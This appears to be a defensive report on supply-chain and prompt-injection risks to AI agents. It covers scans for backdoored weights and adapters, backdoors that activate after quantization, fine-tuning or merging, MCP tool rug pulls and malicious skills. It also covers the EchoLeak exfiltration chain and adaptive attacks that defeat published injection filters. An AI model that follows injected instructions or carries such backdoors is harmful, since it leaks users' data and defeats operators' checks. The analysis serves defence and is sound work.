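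The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 models with this backdoor (85%) and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, and only one when the customer's description allowed the change of address. Its verdicts therefore seem to depend on the right evidence.

The results were much less consistent for other backdoors:

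| Backdoor | Flagged by the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Main change of address | 40 of 47 |
| Change to an address ending not used in designing the method | 14 of 16 |
| Change to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| Main change of address, planted in an adapter | 0 of 48 |

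The adapter result matters most for the office assistant, because its adapter is a likely place for a backdoor. Half of Bulut's page covers a part of the model that these adapters don't change, so that half was blank. The other half rarely contained the word "invalid". An adapter that changed other parts of the model might be easier to read.

A test that ran the models on only six tasks did better. Bulut gave the base model and the fine-tuned model the same tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. With this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor had made "invalid" more likely even without the trigger, but not likely enough to appear in normal answers. A company that can see these probabilities may therefore detect a backdoor that a test of the answers would miss.

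The language model also added less than its results suggest. A short script with fixed rules, given the same page of weight changes, also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

The value of a scan depends on how common backdoors are among the models scanned, which nobody knows. Suppose 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, and a company scans a million models with Bulut's reviewer at the main rates above.

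| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 851 | 149 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 21,853 | 977,147 | 999,000 |
| Total | 22,704 | 977,296 | 1,000,000 |

Only 851 of the 22,704 flagged models have a backdoor, which is just under 4%. The reviewer catches most of the backdoors, but there are so many clean models that its 2.2% false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. A flag is a reason to investigate a model further, but by itself it is weak evidence that the supplier is dishonest.

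Of the 977,296 models that pass the scan, 149 have a backdoor. The scan therefore reduces the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,600. That is useful, but a company that wouldn't accept the original risk might not accept the reduced one either for an agent that can send its confidential files.

The starting risk makes a large difference. If a company already had reason to think that 1 in 10 of the models it was considering had a backdoor, about 81% of the flagged models would have one. The risk for a model that passed would still be about 1 in 60.

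These calculations also assume that the measured rates are exact. Bulut's 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 73% to 96%. At 73%, a model that passed the scan would have about a 1 in 3,600 chance of having a backdoor. The actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 4.07%, in which case only about 2% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

The detection rate could be far lower for a different kind of backdoor. The reviewer caught only 2 of the 16 harmful changes that another language model proposed. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but at that rate a pass would reduce the risk only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,100. In Bulut's test, the reviewer flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters and none of the 48 clean ones, so a pass would give no information about whether one of those adapters was backdoored.

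### Why the rates may not carry over

The model in Bulut's main experiment had 270 million parameters, far fewer than most models that companies use as agents. In a small follow-up with a billion-parameter model, the scan flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. Other methods have done worse as models grew. Khilar cites a detector that separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

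The evidence from larger models is mixed. Bulut describes a concurrent study by Zeng and colleagues (2026) in which language models audited 114 backdoored models with up to 31 billion parameters. The auditors could run the models as well as inspect their weights. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the backdoored models and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 2 of 103 unaltered models. GPT-6 Astra flagged only 1 but gave no verdict on the other 102, so a company would have to decide what to do with them.

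The reviewer also caught fewer models when less of the training data was poisoned. Bulut's reviewer flagged 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but 11 of 16 when 4% were. Bulut did not test shares below 4%.

False alarms may also become more common outside the laboratory. Both weight-reading methods compare the suspect model with clean models that the researchers trained in much the same way, but a real supplier may train its models differently. An early version of Khilar's backdoor detector wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models in a test that included models trained at an unusual speed. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

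The most serious gap is the lack of tests against adaptive attackers. Neither Bulut nor Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the detection method. Khilar did, and found that the backdoor could evade detection with no trade-off. All the detection rates for ordinary backdoors may therefore overstate how well the scans would catch a determined attacker who can read the same papers.

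### Backdoors that no scanner could find

Some backdoors may be undetectable in principle. A backdoor has white-box undetectability if no efficient program can distinguish a model that contains it from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and the architecture. Formally, for every efficient program D, the difference

| Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[D(honest model) = 1] |

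must be negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which computer scientists call polynomial time.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that undetectable backdoors exist for two simple kinds of neural network, if certain mathematical problems are hard. Both kinds have a layer of weights that an honest developer would choose at random. The attacker chooses weights that look random but contain a secret pattern. A scanner that could detect the backdoor could also solve one of the hard problems.

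For the first kind of network, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, the task of detecting a faint wave-like pattern along a secret direction in random-looking data. For the second, it is sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), where the hidden direction involves only a few of the data's many coordinates. Cryptographers and statisticians believe both problems are hard for suitable settings, but nobody has proved it.

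*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to language models. The result relies on a method for hiding a secret signal in ordinary-looking text and on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. The theorem compares a backdoored model with an honestly trained one that its developer has also obfuscated. Ordinary open-weight models aren't obfuscated this way, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

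In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted another well-known hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The refutation does not break the assumptions behind the backdoor theorems, because they concern programs that run in polynomial time, and the new 3-SAT algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial. Translating a problem behind those theorems into 3-SAT also makes it larger, which can cancel out the gain. However, some estimates of exactly how long it takes to solve lattice problems, which are closely related to Continuous Learning With Errors, relied on the hypothesis and have lost that support.

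One result would hold even if all these problems turned out to be easy to solve. Khilar cites work by Bogdanov and colleagues on a class of deep networks in which a backdoor can go undetected even by a scanner with unlimited computing power.

If their assumptions hold, the theorems together rule out an efficient scanner that catches every backdoor in every kind of model. But they all assume an attacker who deliberately constructs the weights, so they don't imply that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. Most attackers would find it much easier to fine-tune a model on poisoned examples.

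According to Khilar, Kaneko argues that backdoors planted by poisoning must be detectable in principle. For poisoning to work, the model must learn from examples to recognise the trigger. If no efficient program can learn to do that, the attack fails. If the model can learn it, an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct the rule.

This argument doesn't provide a working scanner, and the auditor may not know where to look. Khilar's second attack defeated the method using ordinary fine-tuning with one extra term in the training objective. Anyone who trains and uploads their own adapter has enough control over training to carry out such an attack.

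## What can change after a model has been scanned?

A scan covers one set of files at one moment, but the parts of an agent change on separate schedules. Suppose the company scans the office assistant's base model on Monday and finds nothing. On Tuesday an engineer adds the adapter and compresses the model to run on a cheaper server. On Wednesday the expense skill updates itself, and a week later the supplier of a calendar tool rewrites the tool's description. Monday's result may still be correct for the original model, but the company no longer runs that model, and the scan never covered the skill or the tool.

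### Compressing the model

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. In its simplest form, it replaces a weight w with

ŵ = s · round(w / s)

where s is the gap between the values that the compressed format allows. If s is 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different models therefore have the same compressed version. If two of them behave differently, at least one must also behave differently from the version they share. An attacker can use this to publish a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once a user compresses it. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) was an early demonstration with language models.

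In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) tested two translation models on invented military messages in English. At full precision, neither model confused friendly forces with enemy forces in its Ukrainian translations. After compression, the models reversed up to 85% of the terms for friendly and enemy forces. The artificial messages may have made the attack easier to plant. The researchers also report a drop of 5 to 6 points in translation quality, which a strict acceptance test might catch.

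The compression method mattered as well as the number of bits. The table shows the share of terms that models reversed when their attack targeted one 8-bit method.

| Model | 8-bit method | 4-bit method NF4 | Two other 4-bit methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% |
| M2M100 | 86.4% | 5.5% | about 6.2% |

An attacker who guesses the wrong compression method may fail. A company also can't test one compressed version of a model and assume that another will behave the same way.

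More complicated compression is also vulnerable. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked nine types of compression used in GGUF files. In one of their tests, compression raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points.

### Training it further

Fine-tuning a downloaded model on harmless data can activate a behaviour that an attacker planted in it. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with models whose planted behaviour appeared only after someone else had fine-tuned them. The attacker did not need to know what data would be used. Companies often fine-tune downloaded models on their own data, and they generally assume that any change in behaviour will come from that data.

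A compromised version of the model Phi-2 mentioned a planted advertising phrase in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. An ordinary version never used the phrase before or after the same training. The increase depended on the data. Fine-tuning the compromised version on a set of general instructions instead brought the rate to only 0.6%.

In another experiment, a compromised Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before training on the mathematics problems and 94.7% afterward. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, but the unaltered model's compliance rose much less, from 4.4% to 24.2%.

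These were all small models, and the attack reduced some of their abilities. The compromised Llama model scored 56.4 on a standard mathematics test, compared with 68.5 for the original. A company might not notice such a gap, or might blame it on something else. If the company scanned the model only before fine-tuning, it would have no later scan result to alert it.

### Merging models and combining adapters

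Model merging combines several fine-tuned models without further training. A common method adds up the changes that fine-tuning made to a shared base model:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ₁[θ₁ − θ(base)] + λ₂[θ₂ − θ(base)]

Here each θ is a model's full set of weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ control how much of each change to include. The merged weights usually differ from those of both source models, so scans of the source models don't cover them.

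In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built models that appeared harmless separately but had a backdoor once merged. Merging raised the attack's success rate from no better than random guessing to nearly 100%. Even the detectors with the most information that they tested found nothing wrong with the separate models.

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss of safety. Language models merged from altered models gave harmful answers to 71.9% to 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% when the unaltered originals were merged. But two of the altered Llama models already gave harmful answers to 23.3% and 26.3% of requests before merging, compared with 1.0% and 3.1% for their originals. A company that compared each altered model with its original would have had a warning.

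Users can also load several adapters together, and adapters that test as safe individually can be unsafe together. *LoRango* (2026) demonstrated this with image-generation models. The altered adapters produced the attacker's result 2.8% to 4.6% of the time when loaded alone, but when loaded as a matched pair they did so 97.9% of the time on one model and 98.7% on another. The second adapter's presence triggered the attack, so the user's prompt didn't need to contain a trigger. The experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work on a language model.

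Testing every combination in advance quickly becomes impractical. A collection of 20 adapters has 190 pairs and about a million combinations of any size. The company only has to test the combinations it runs, if it knows which ones those are.

Combining adapters can also spread an ordinary backdoor. *LoRATK* found that a backdoored adapter could keep its backdoor when merged, without retraining, with adapters that improve a model's performance. An attacker could then offer the result as a useful download. Adapters made without malicious intent can cause problems too. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon) reports that some public adapters don't match the version of the base model that a user expects, and nothing warns the user. A test of such an adapter may therefore have used a different model from the one the company runs.

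### Where to scan the model

The most important scan is therefore the one run after the last change to the weights, with the same compression and adapters that the company will use. An early scan is still worthwhile because it may let the company reject a bad model before spending money adapting it.

Dardini and colleagues also suggest giving the full-precision and compressed versions of a model the same inputs and comparing the outputs. This could expose the reversed translations, since the compressed models made those errors on ordinary military messages. The comparison would be less useful against a backdoor that also needs a secret phrase.

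### Tools that change after approval

Even a scan of the final model does not cover the tools connected to it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. It sends the harness a description of each tool, which the harness adds to the prompt.

Some harnesses ask the user to approve a server when it first connects. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) warned that the server can change a tool's description after this approval, which security researchers call a rug pull. The office assistant's calendar tool might begin with an accurate description of how to look up meetings. The server's operator could later add an instruction to copy outgoing email to another address. The model would receive the new text the next time the harness fetched the description,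 even if no employee had asked about a meeting.

The harness may not detect a changed tool definition because of how it records approvals. *ETDI* (2025) explains that standard MCP software often identifies an approved tool by its name or keeps the approval for the session. It doesn't usually compare the tool's full definition with the approved one before each use. If the name and version number stay the same, the user gets no new approval request. *MCP-38* (2026) reports that MCP software still did not alert users to changed definitions.

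*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry to measure how often they change. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. Kraishan classes the changes at 40.6% of these servers as silent, because the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server's address moved to a different host but its registry name stayed the same.

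Most of these changes may be harmless. A corrected description counts as a silent change, and a business can move to a new host for ordinary reasons. Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security warning, but only 56% of the warnings in a hand-checked sample were correct. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so Kraishan could not measure changes to the text that most influences the model.

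*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) describes a study by Bharti that found a lower figure. Bharti followed 19,099 servers for 88.6 days, and only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten in that time. The two results are compatible because Kraishan's percentages exclude servers with a single version, cover versions published over about a year, and include changes of package and address. The silent changes Kraishan found affected about 17% of servers in the whole registry.

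### Malicious skills

Employees can also add skills long after the company has scanned the model. Scripts in a skill usually run with the user's full privileges on the computer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for malicious skills in two community registries. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and searched the instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, using a language model to help interpret the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates. They ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and recorded what it did. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 skills that had done something suspicious.

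Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills, or about 1 in 630 of the original collection. One was an email skill that secretly copied every message to an attacker. A single group or person was responsible for more than half of them. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

A scan for malicious code would have missed many of the 632 security problems in the confirmed skills, because 84.2% were in the plain-language instructions and 8.5% were in scripts.

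The true number of malicious skills was probably higher. Liu and colleagues examined a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates. About 2% were attacks that needed several sessions to work, which suggests roughly 80 more among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not activated within 60 seconds. A dormant trigger doesn't prove that a skill is malicious, so this figure can't be added to the total, but it does show that a short test reveals little about delayed behaviour.

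Later searches found more malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 in a collection of about 150,000, including 262 in three registries that already had security checks. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that a single campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, another public registry, making up roughly 20% of the registry. The risk of picking a malicious skill can therefore differ enormously between registries and from month to month.

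The payload may not be in the skill when it is scanned. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. A scan of the skill might find only what looks like a normal installation step, and the attacker could later change the program that step installs.

Blocking known malicious skills by name has limited value for a similar reason. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, found attackers republishing the same skill under new names and authors.

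### The Amazon Q update

A payload can also arrive in an official update from a well-known company. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes how an attacker got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of the extension, which adds Amazon's AI coding assistant to the Visual Studio Code editor. The attacker obtained an access token from the extension's build system that had broader permissions than it needed, and used it to add code to the extension's public source repository. The release process then included the code automatically.

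The release process let through the attacker's code, which was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database run by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the code ran when the extension started but that the call failed because of a syntax error in the code. According to AWS, this prevented the code from changing any of its services or its customers' systems.

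AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released version 1.85.0 without the malicious code. It also told customers to remove the old version, because withdrawing it did not delete installed copies. Scanning the language model would not have helped, since the attacker changed only the software around it.

Configuration files can create a similar risk. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the software behind its Amazon Q plugins. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. The user might reasonably have thought they were agreeing only to open some code.

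Some harnesses also support hooks, commands that run automatically at set points, such as start-up. Matsuoka lists hooks as one place where a payload can persist, and says that attacks by self-spreading package worms have already occurred. If a worm wrote a hook into an agent's settings, uninstalling the infected package might leave the hook in place. Matsuoka therefore recommends rebuilding the software environment after such an attack and replacing every credential the payload could have reached.

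### What a signature proves

Digital signatures are a common way to detect tampering. The publisher's software calculates a hash of the release, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. The user's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key.

A valid signature shows that the signer had the publisher's secret key and that nobody has altered the file since. Checking the signature against the original developer's key would expose a model that someone had modified and uploaded to another site. But a valid signature doesn't show that the file is harmless, or that the publisher knew everything it contained.

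The attacker added malicious code to Amazon Q before AWS built the release. If AWS then signed version 1.84.0 as usual, the signature would have been valid despite the malicious code, because the file did come from AWS and nobody had altered it afterwards. A backdoored adapter signed by the person who planted the backdoor would also pass a signature check.

Hashes and signatures are still useful after an attack is discovered. AWS published the hash of version 1.84.0, which let customers identify the bad release precisely. Without such a record, a company may struggle to tell which of its agents used a compromised part.

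### What pinning covers

Pinning means specifying the exact version of a part and refusing any other. A company that had pinned the Amazon Q extension to an earlier version would not have received the malicious version, 1.84.0, but one that had pinned it to 1.84.0 would have kept the malicious code after AWS released the replacement. Pinning delays security fixes as well as harmful updates, so someone has to keep reviewing the pinned versions.

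A version number is weaker evidence than a hash, because a publisher can change the contents without changing the number. Invariant Labs recommends pinning tools by the hash of their description. The office assistant's harness could save this hash when the company approves the calendar tool, recalculate it at each connection, and block the tool if it has changed.

This would stop a changed description from reaching the model, but the tool's code may run on a server that the company doesn't control. The server's operator could change what the tool does without changing its description. *ProbeID* (2026) found seven tools whose answers to identical test calls had changed, even though the recorded version of every server was the same. Such a change isn't necessarily malicious, since a tool that reports current conditions should give different answers on different days.

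*ProbeID* also tested a direct check of behaviour. The check records a tool's answers to a few test calls when the tool is approved, measures how much they normally vary, and repeats the calls later. In an experiment with tools that underwent a rug pull, this cut the number of corrupted calls from 93 to 20. However, the check blocked only three of the seven changed tools that *ProbeID* had found in the registry. Three of the four it let through had just one recorded test call, which was too few to tell a real change from normal variation. An attacker who could recognise the test calls might also answer them normally.

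### Approving and scanning again

The company could instead require a new approval whenever a part changes. This would give someone a chance to notice a new instruction in a tool's description, but there could be many changes to review. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared an initial set of tools with their latest versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of them and withdrawn another 22.1%. At that rate, a company with 40 tools would have to review changes to 13 and would lose about 9 more. Employees who see mostly harmless changes may begin to approve them without reading them.

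A useful approval request would show exactly what changed and highlight new permissions or network addresses. Such a request still might not have stopped the Amazon Q release, because it would have been for an official update from a trusted company. The reviewer would have had to read the new code and recognise its purpose.

The most thorough option is to treat every change as a new version of the whole assistant. The company would scan and test the weights, adapter, chat template, tokenizer, skills, settings and tool descriptions together, and record their hashes. The harness would not start if any hash differed from the approved record. The record would need protection, since an attacker who could edit it could approve their own changes. Matsuoka recommends restoring settings from signed copies that the agent can't modify.

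Scanning every update raises the chance of a false alarm. The AI reviewer described in the previous section wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models. If a company used it on 50 clean updates in a year, and each had the same independent chance of a false alarm, there would be about a two-in-three chance of at least one. Switching to a cheaper reviewer may not help. When Bulut replaced GPT-6 Astra with an open-weight model running locally, the new reviewer flagged none of the 47 backdoored models.

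Scanning again also doesn't make the scanner better at detecting a payload it missed the first time. Some of what the office assistant reads is new with every request, including incoming email, search results and messages from the invoice agent. The company can't approve this text in advance, so any check on it has to run while the assistant is working.

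## Why do prompt filters let harmful text through?

A company that can't approve text in advance usually relies on a prompt filter to check it as it arrives. Harmful text can bypass the filter, or the filter can check the text and fail to flag it. A missed detection is harder to fix than a bypass because a malicious instruction can look just like an ordinary one.

### How a filter reaches a decision

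Suppose the office assistant's search returns the cleaning contract. The harness sends the text to the filter before adding it to the prompt. Small filters can read only a few hundred words at a time, so the harness may have to split a long contract into pieces, which the filter scores separately.

Many filters are classifiers that a developer has trained for this one job. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested four filters, at least three of which followed the same recipe. Their developers took BERT, a small language model from 2018, and trained it further on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. A classifier of this kind gives each new text a score s, typically between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the text looks more like an attack. The filter blocks the text if

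s ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer or the company has chosen.

Other filters use a judge model, a general language model with written instructions for deciding whether a text is an attack. A judge can take more into account, such as what the employee asked for, but it is slower and costs more to run. It also has to read the attacker's text, which may influence its verdict. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used to judge safety have the same weaknesses as the models they protect.

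Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. This is a particular problem for agents because they read so much. Suppose a task involves 50 harmless passages and the filter wrongly flags 1% of such passages. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A higher threshold might reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per passage and the chance of an interrupted task to about 5%, but the filter would then miss more attacks. Employees notice interrupted tasks far more often than attacks, so a company will probably feel more pressure to raise the threshold than to lower it.

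When the filter flags a passage, the harness can withhold it, stop the task or ask the employee what to do. The harness also needs a rule for when the filter crashes or takes too long. If it fails open, it adds the text to the prompt unchecked, so the assistant keeps working without a filter until someone repairs the fault. If it fails closed, it withholds the text, so a broken filter can stop the assistant. Failing closed is safer for an agent that can send email, though some work is lost.

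### Why the filter's position matters

When an employee asks an agent to summarize a cleaning contract, a filter on the employee's messages correctly passes the request. If the contract contains an indirect prompt injection, the payload enters the prompt afterward, when the harness appends the contract. Even an accurate filter will miss the payload if the harness doesn't send the contract through the filter.

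Checking only the user's message makes more sense for a public chatbot, where the main concern is jailbreaking (users trying to make the model break its developer's rules). A company that reuses a chatbot's filter for an agent may still apply it only to the user's message, even though the attacker is now someone other than the user.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attempts, where the malicious instruction came in the user's message, and 3.77% of indirect ones, where it came in content such as an email, web page or tool response. These figures measure the model's own resistance in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach. They suggest that models are more vulnerable to malicious instructions in the text that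 a user-message filter doesn't check.

The company could instead send every tool result through the filter, but a task with dozens of tool calls would need dozens of extra checks, each adding some delay. Someone would also have to connect the filter to every new tool. Even filtering every result from now on wouldn't remove anything harmful the agent had already stored. Matsuoka points out that removing a malicious email does not remove a rule that an earlier message left in memory, and payloads that wait in memory are difficult for other defences too.

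### Why the text may not reveal an attack

A filter that checks only the words of an email has to treat identical messages the same way, whoever sent them. For example, the office assistant should probably comply with "Please send all future invoices to the address below" if the email comes from the finance director, but the same sentence from a stranger posing as a supplier is attempted fraud.

Better training can't teach a filter to separate fraudulent from legitimate uses of the same sentence. Suppose a sentence appears in 1,000 of a company's emails, 2 of which are fraudulent. Blocking the sentence stops both frauds but also blocks 998 legitimate emails, while allowing it lets both frauds through. Telling them apart requires information outside the text: who sent the email, what that person may ask for, and what the employee using the AI assistant wanted it to do.

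A filter can do better if it knows what the employee asked the agent to do. If the employee asked only for a summary of a cleaning contract, an instruction in the contract to change the payment details is suspicious whoever wrote it. However, employees also give agents open-ended jobs, such as dealing with everything in an inbox. The agent then has to follow some of the instructions in the emails, so the filter needs to know which senders can give which instructions. Some designs avoid the problem by separating instructions from data, so they don't rely on recognising malicious sentences.

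Other defences look for the payload's effect on a model. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably overridden that instruction. MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's real request and then with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the instruction for that call probably came from the tool results rather than the user.

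Data Sentinel and MELON both use more evidence than the wording alone, but Nasr and colleagues defeated them. Their attacks always got past Data Sentinel. They succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. A payload can evade this kind of check if it affects the agent during the real task but not during the test.

### EchoLeak

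A filter in a widely used product failed even though it checked the right text. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and files, had a classifier to detect indirect prompt injections. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could still make Copilot leak confidential data, and they called the vulnerability EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes it as the first known case in which a prompt injection could extract data from an AI product in real use.

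The attack began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. It needed no attachment, and the employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot's retrieval system fetched the email along with the relevant files. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded like a normal request to a human reader. According to Reddy and Gujral, the classifier would have flagged a blunt order to ignore previous instructions, but it let this version through.

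This was a missed detection, so installing the same classifier in more places would not have helped.

Two later controls also failed. Copilot couldn't send email, so the payload made it put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. A second filter was meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed this link because of its format. The user's browser automatically tried to load the image. A security policy allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that could fetch content from other addresses, and it passed the request to the attacker's server.

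Aim reported the problem privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft also added options to stop Copilot from using outside email in some situations. Excluding outside email removes the need to recognise malicious messages, but Copilot's answers may then omit useful information.

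### Filters against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a filter on a fixed set of known attacks. The filter tends to do well because it was usually trained on similar examples. A real attacker can keep changing the text until it gets past the filter, and an adaptive attacker also uses knowledge of the defence to decide what to change.

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations presented the best-known study of this difference at USENIX Security in 2026. They attacked 12 published defences with automated methods that generated a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat the defences.

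| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist attacks | 100% |
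| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks, and the others defend against prompt injection. The tests also differed, so the table is not a ranking. Most of these defences had looked far better in their developers' own tests. For example, only 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark had succeeded against MetaSecAlign.

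The successful attack texts often contained nothing obviously harmful. Some read like a routine company policy that the agent had to follow before it could finish the user's task. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the filters could not have caught such texts without flagging many more harmless ones. The filters already had higher false-alarm rates than the other defences. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

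The automated attacks on the filters used the verdict and confidence score returned after each attempt. Many real attackers don't get this feedback. Someone who emails a payload to the office assistant may not even learn whether the assistant read it. The lack of feedback gives the company limited protection, however, because an attacker could study a copy of any publicly available filter. The human competitors also succeeded in every scenario, even with limited feedback, and produced 123 successful injections against the filters under the strictest setting. But a single success among 500 people was enough to defeat a scenario, so this doesn't mean that a typical attacker would succeed.

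The success rates come from a search that could try many texts for each scenario, so they shouldn't be read as the share of malicious emails that would get through. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take.

More recent tests show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an agent over several rounds and changes its approach after each response. The attacker's first attempt succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, so a test that stopped there would have made almost any agent look safe. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted nearly all attempts to disguise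 a request in a fixed way, and most of the remaining failures came from adaptive attacks. These attacks were jailbreaks, so the rates don't carry over to injections.

### How current models perform

The models in these agents have improved a great deal since 2025. Developers now publish injection tests in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Most of these tests measure whether an attack on the whole agent succeeds, which requires the payload to get past any active filter and the model to follow it.

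| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker | 3.77% per attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.21% per attempt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
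| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 2.0% within 15 attempts |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI trained its automated attacker to find injections that work, so this is a harder test than a list of old attacks. But OpenAI also used the same approach to train Astra to resist injections, so Astra's very low rate may partly reflect training against similar attacks.

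The 1,810 attacks came from public contests in attacking AI agents that Gray Swan, a security company, ran earlier in 2026. The set was fixed, so nobody had adjusted the attacks to Astra. An attacker who did might succeed more than 8.5% of the time. The OpenAI and Anthropic results may also come from different sets of attacks, so the table doesn't show that one company's models are safer than the other's.

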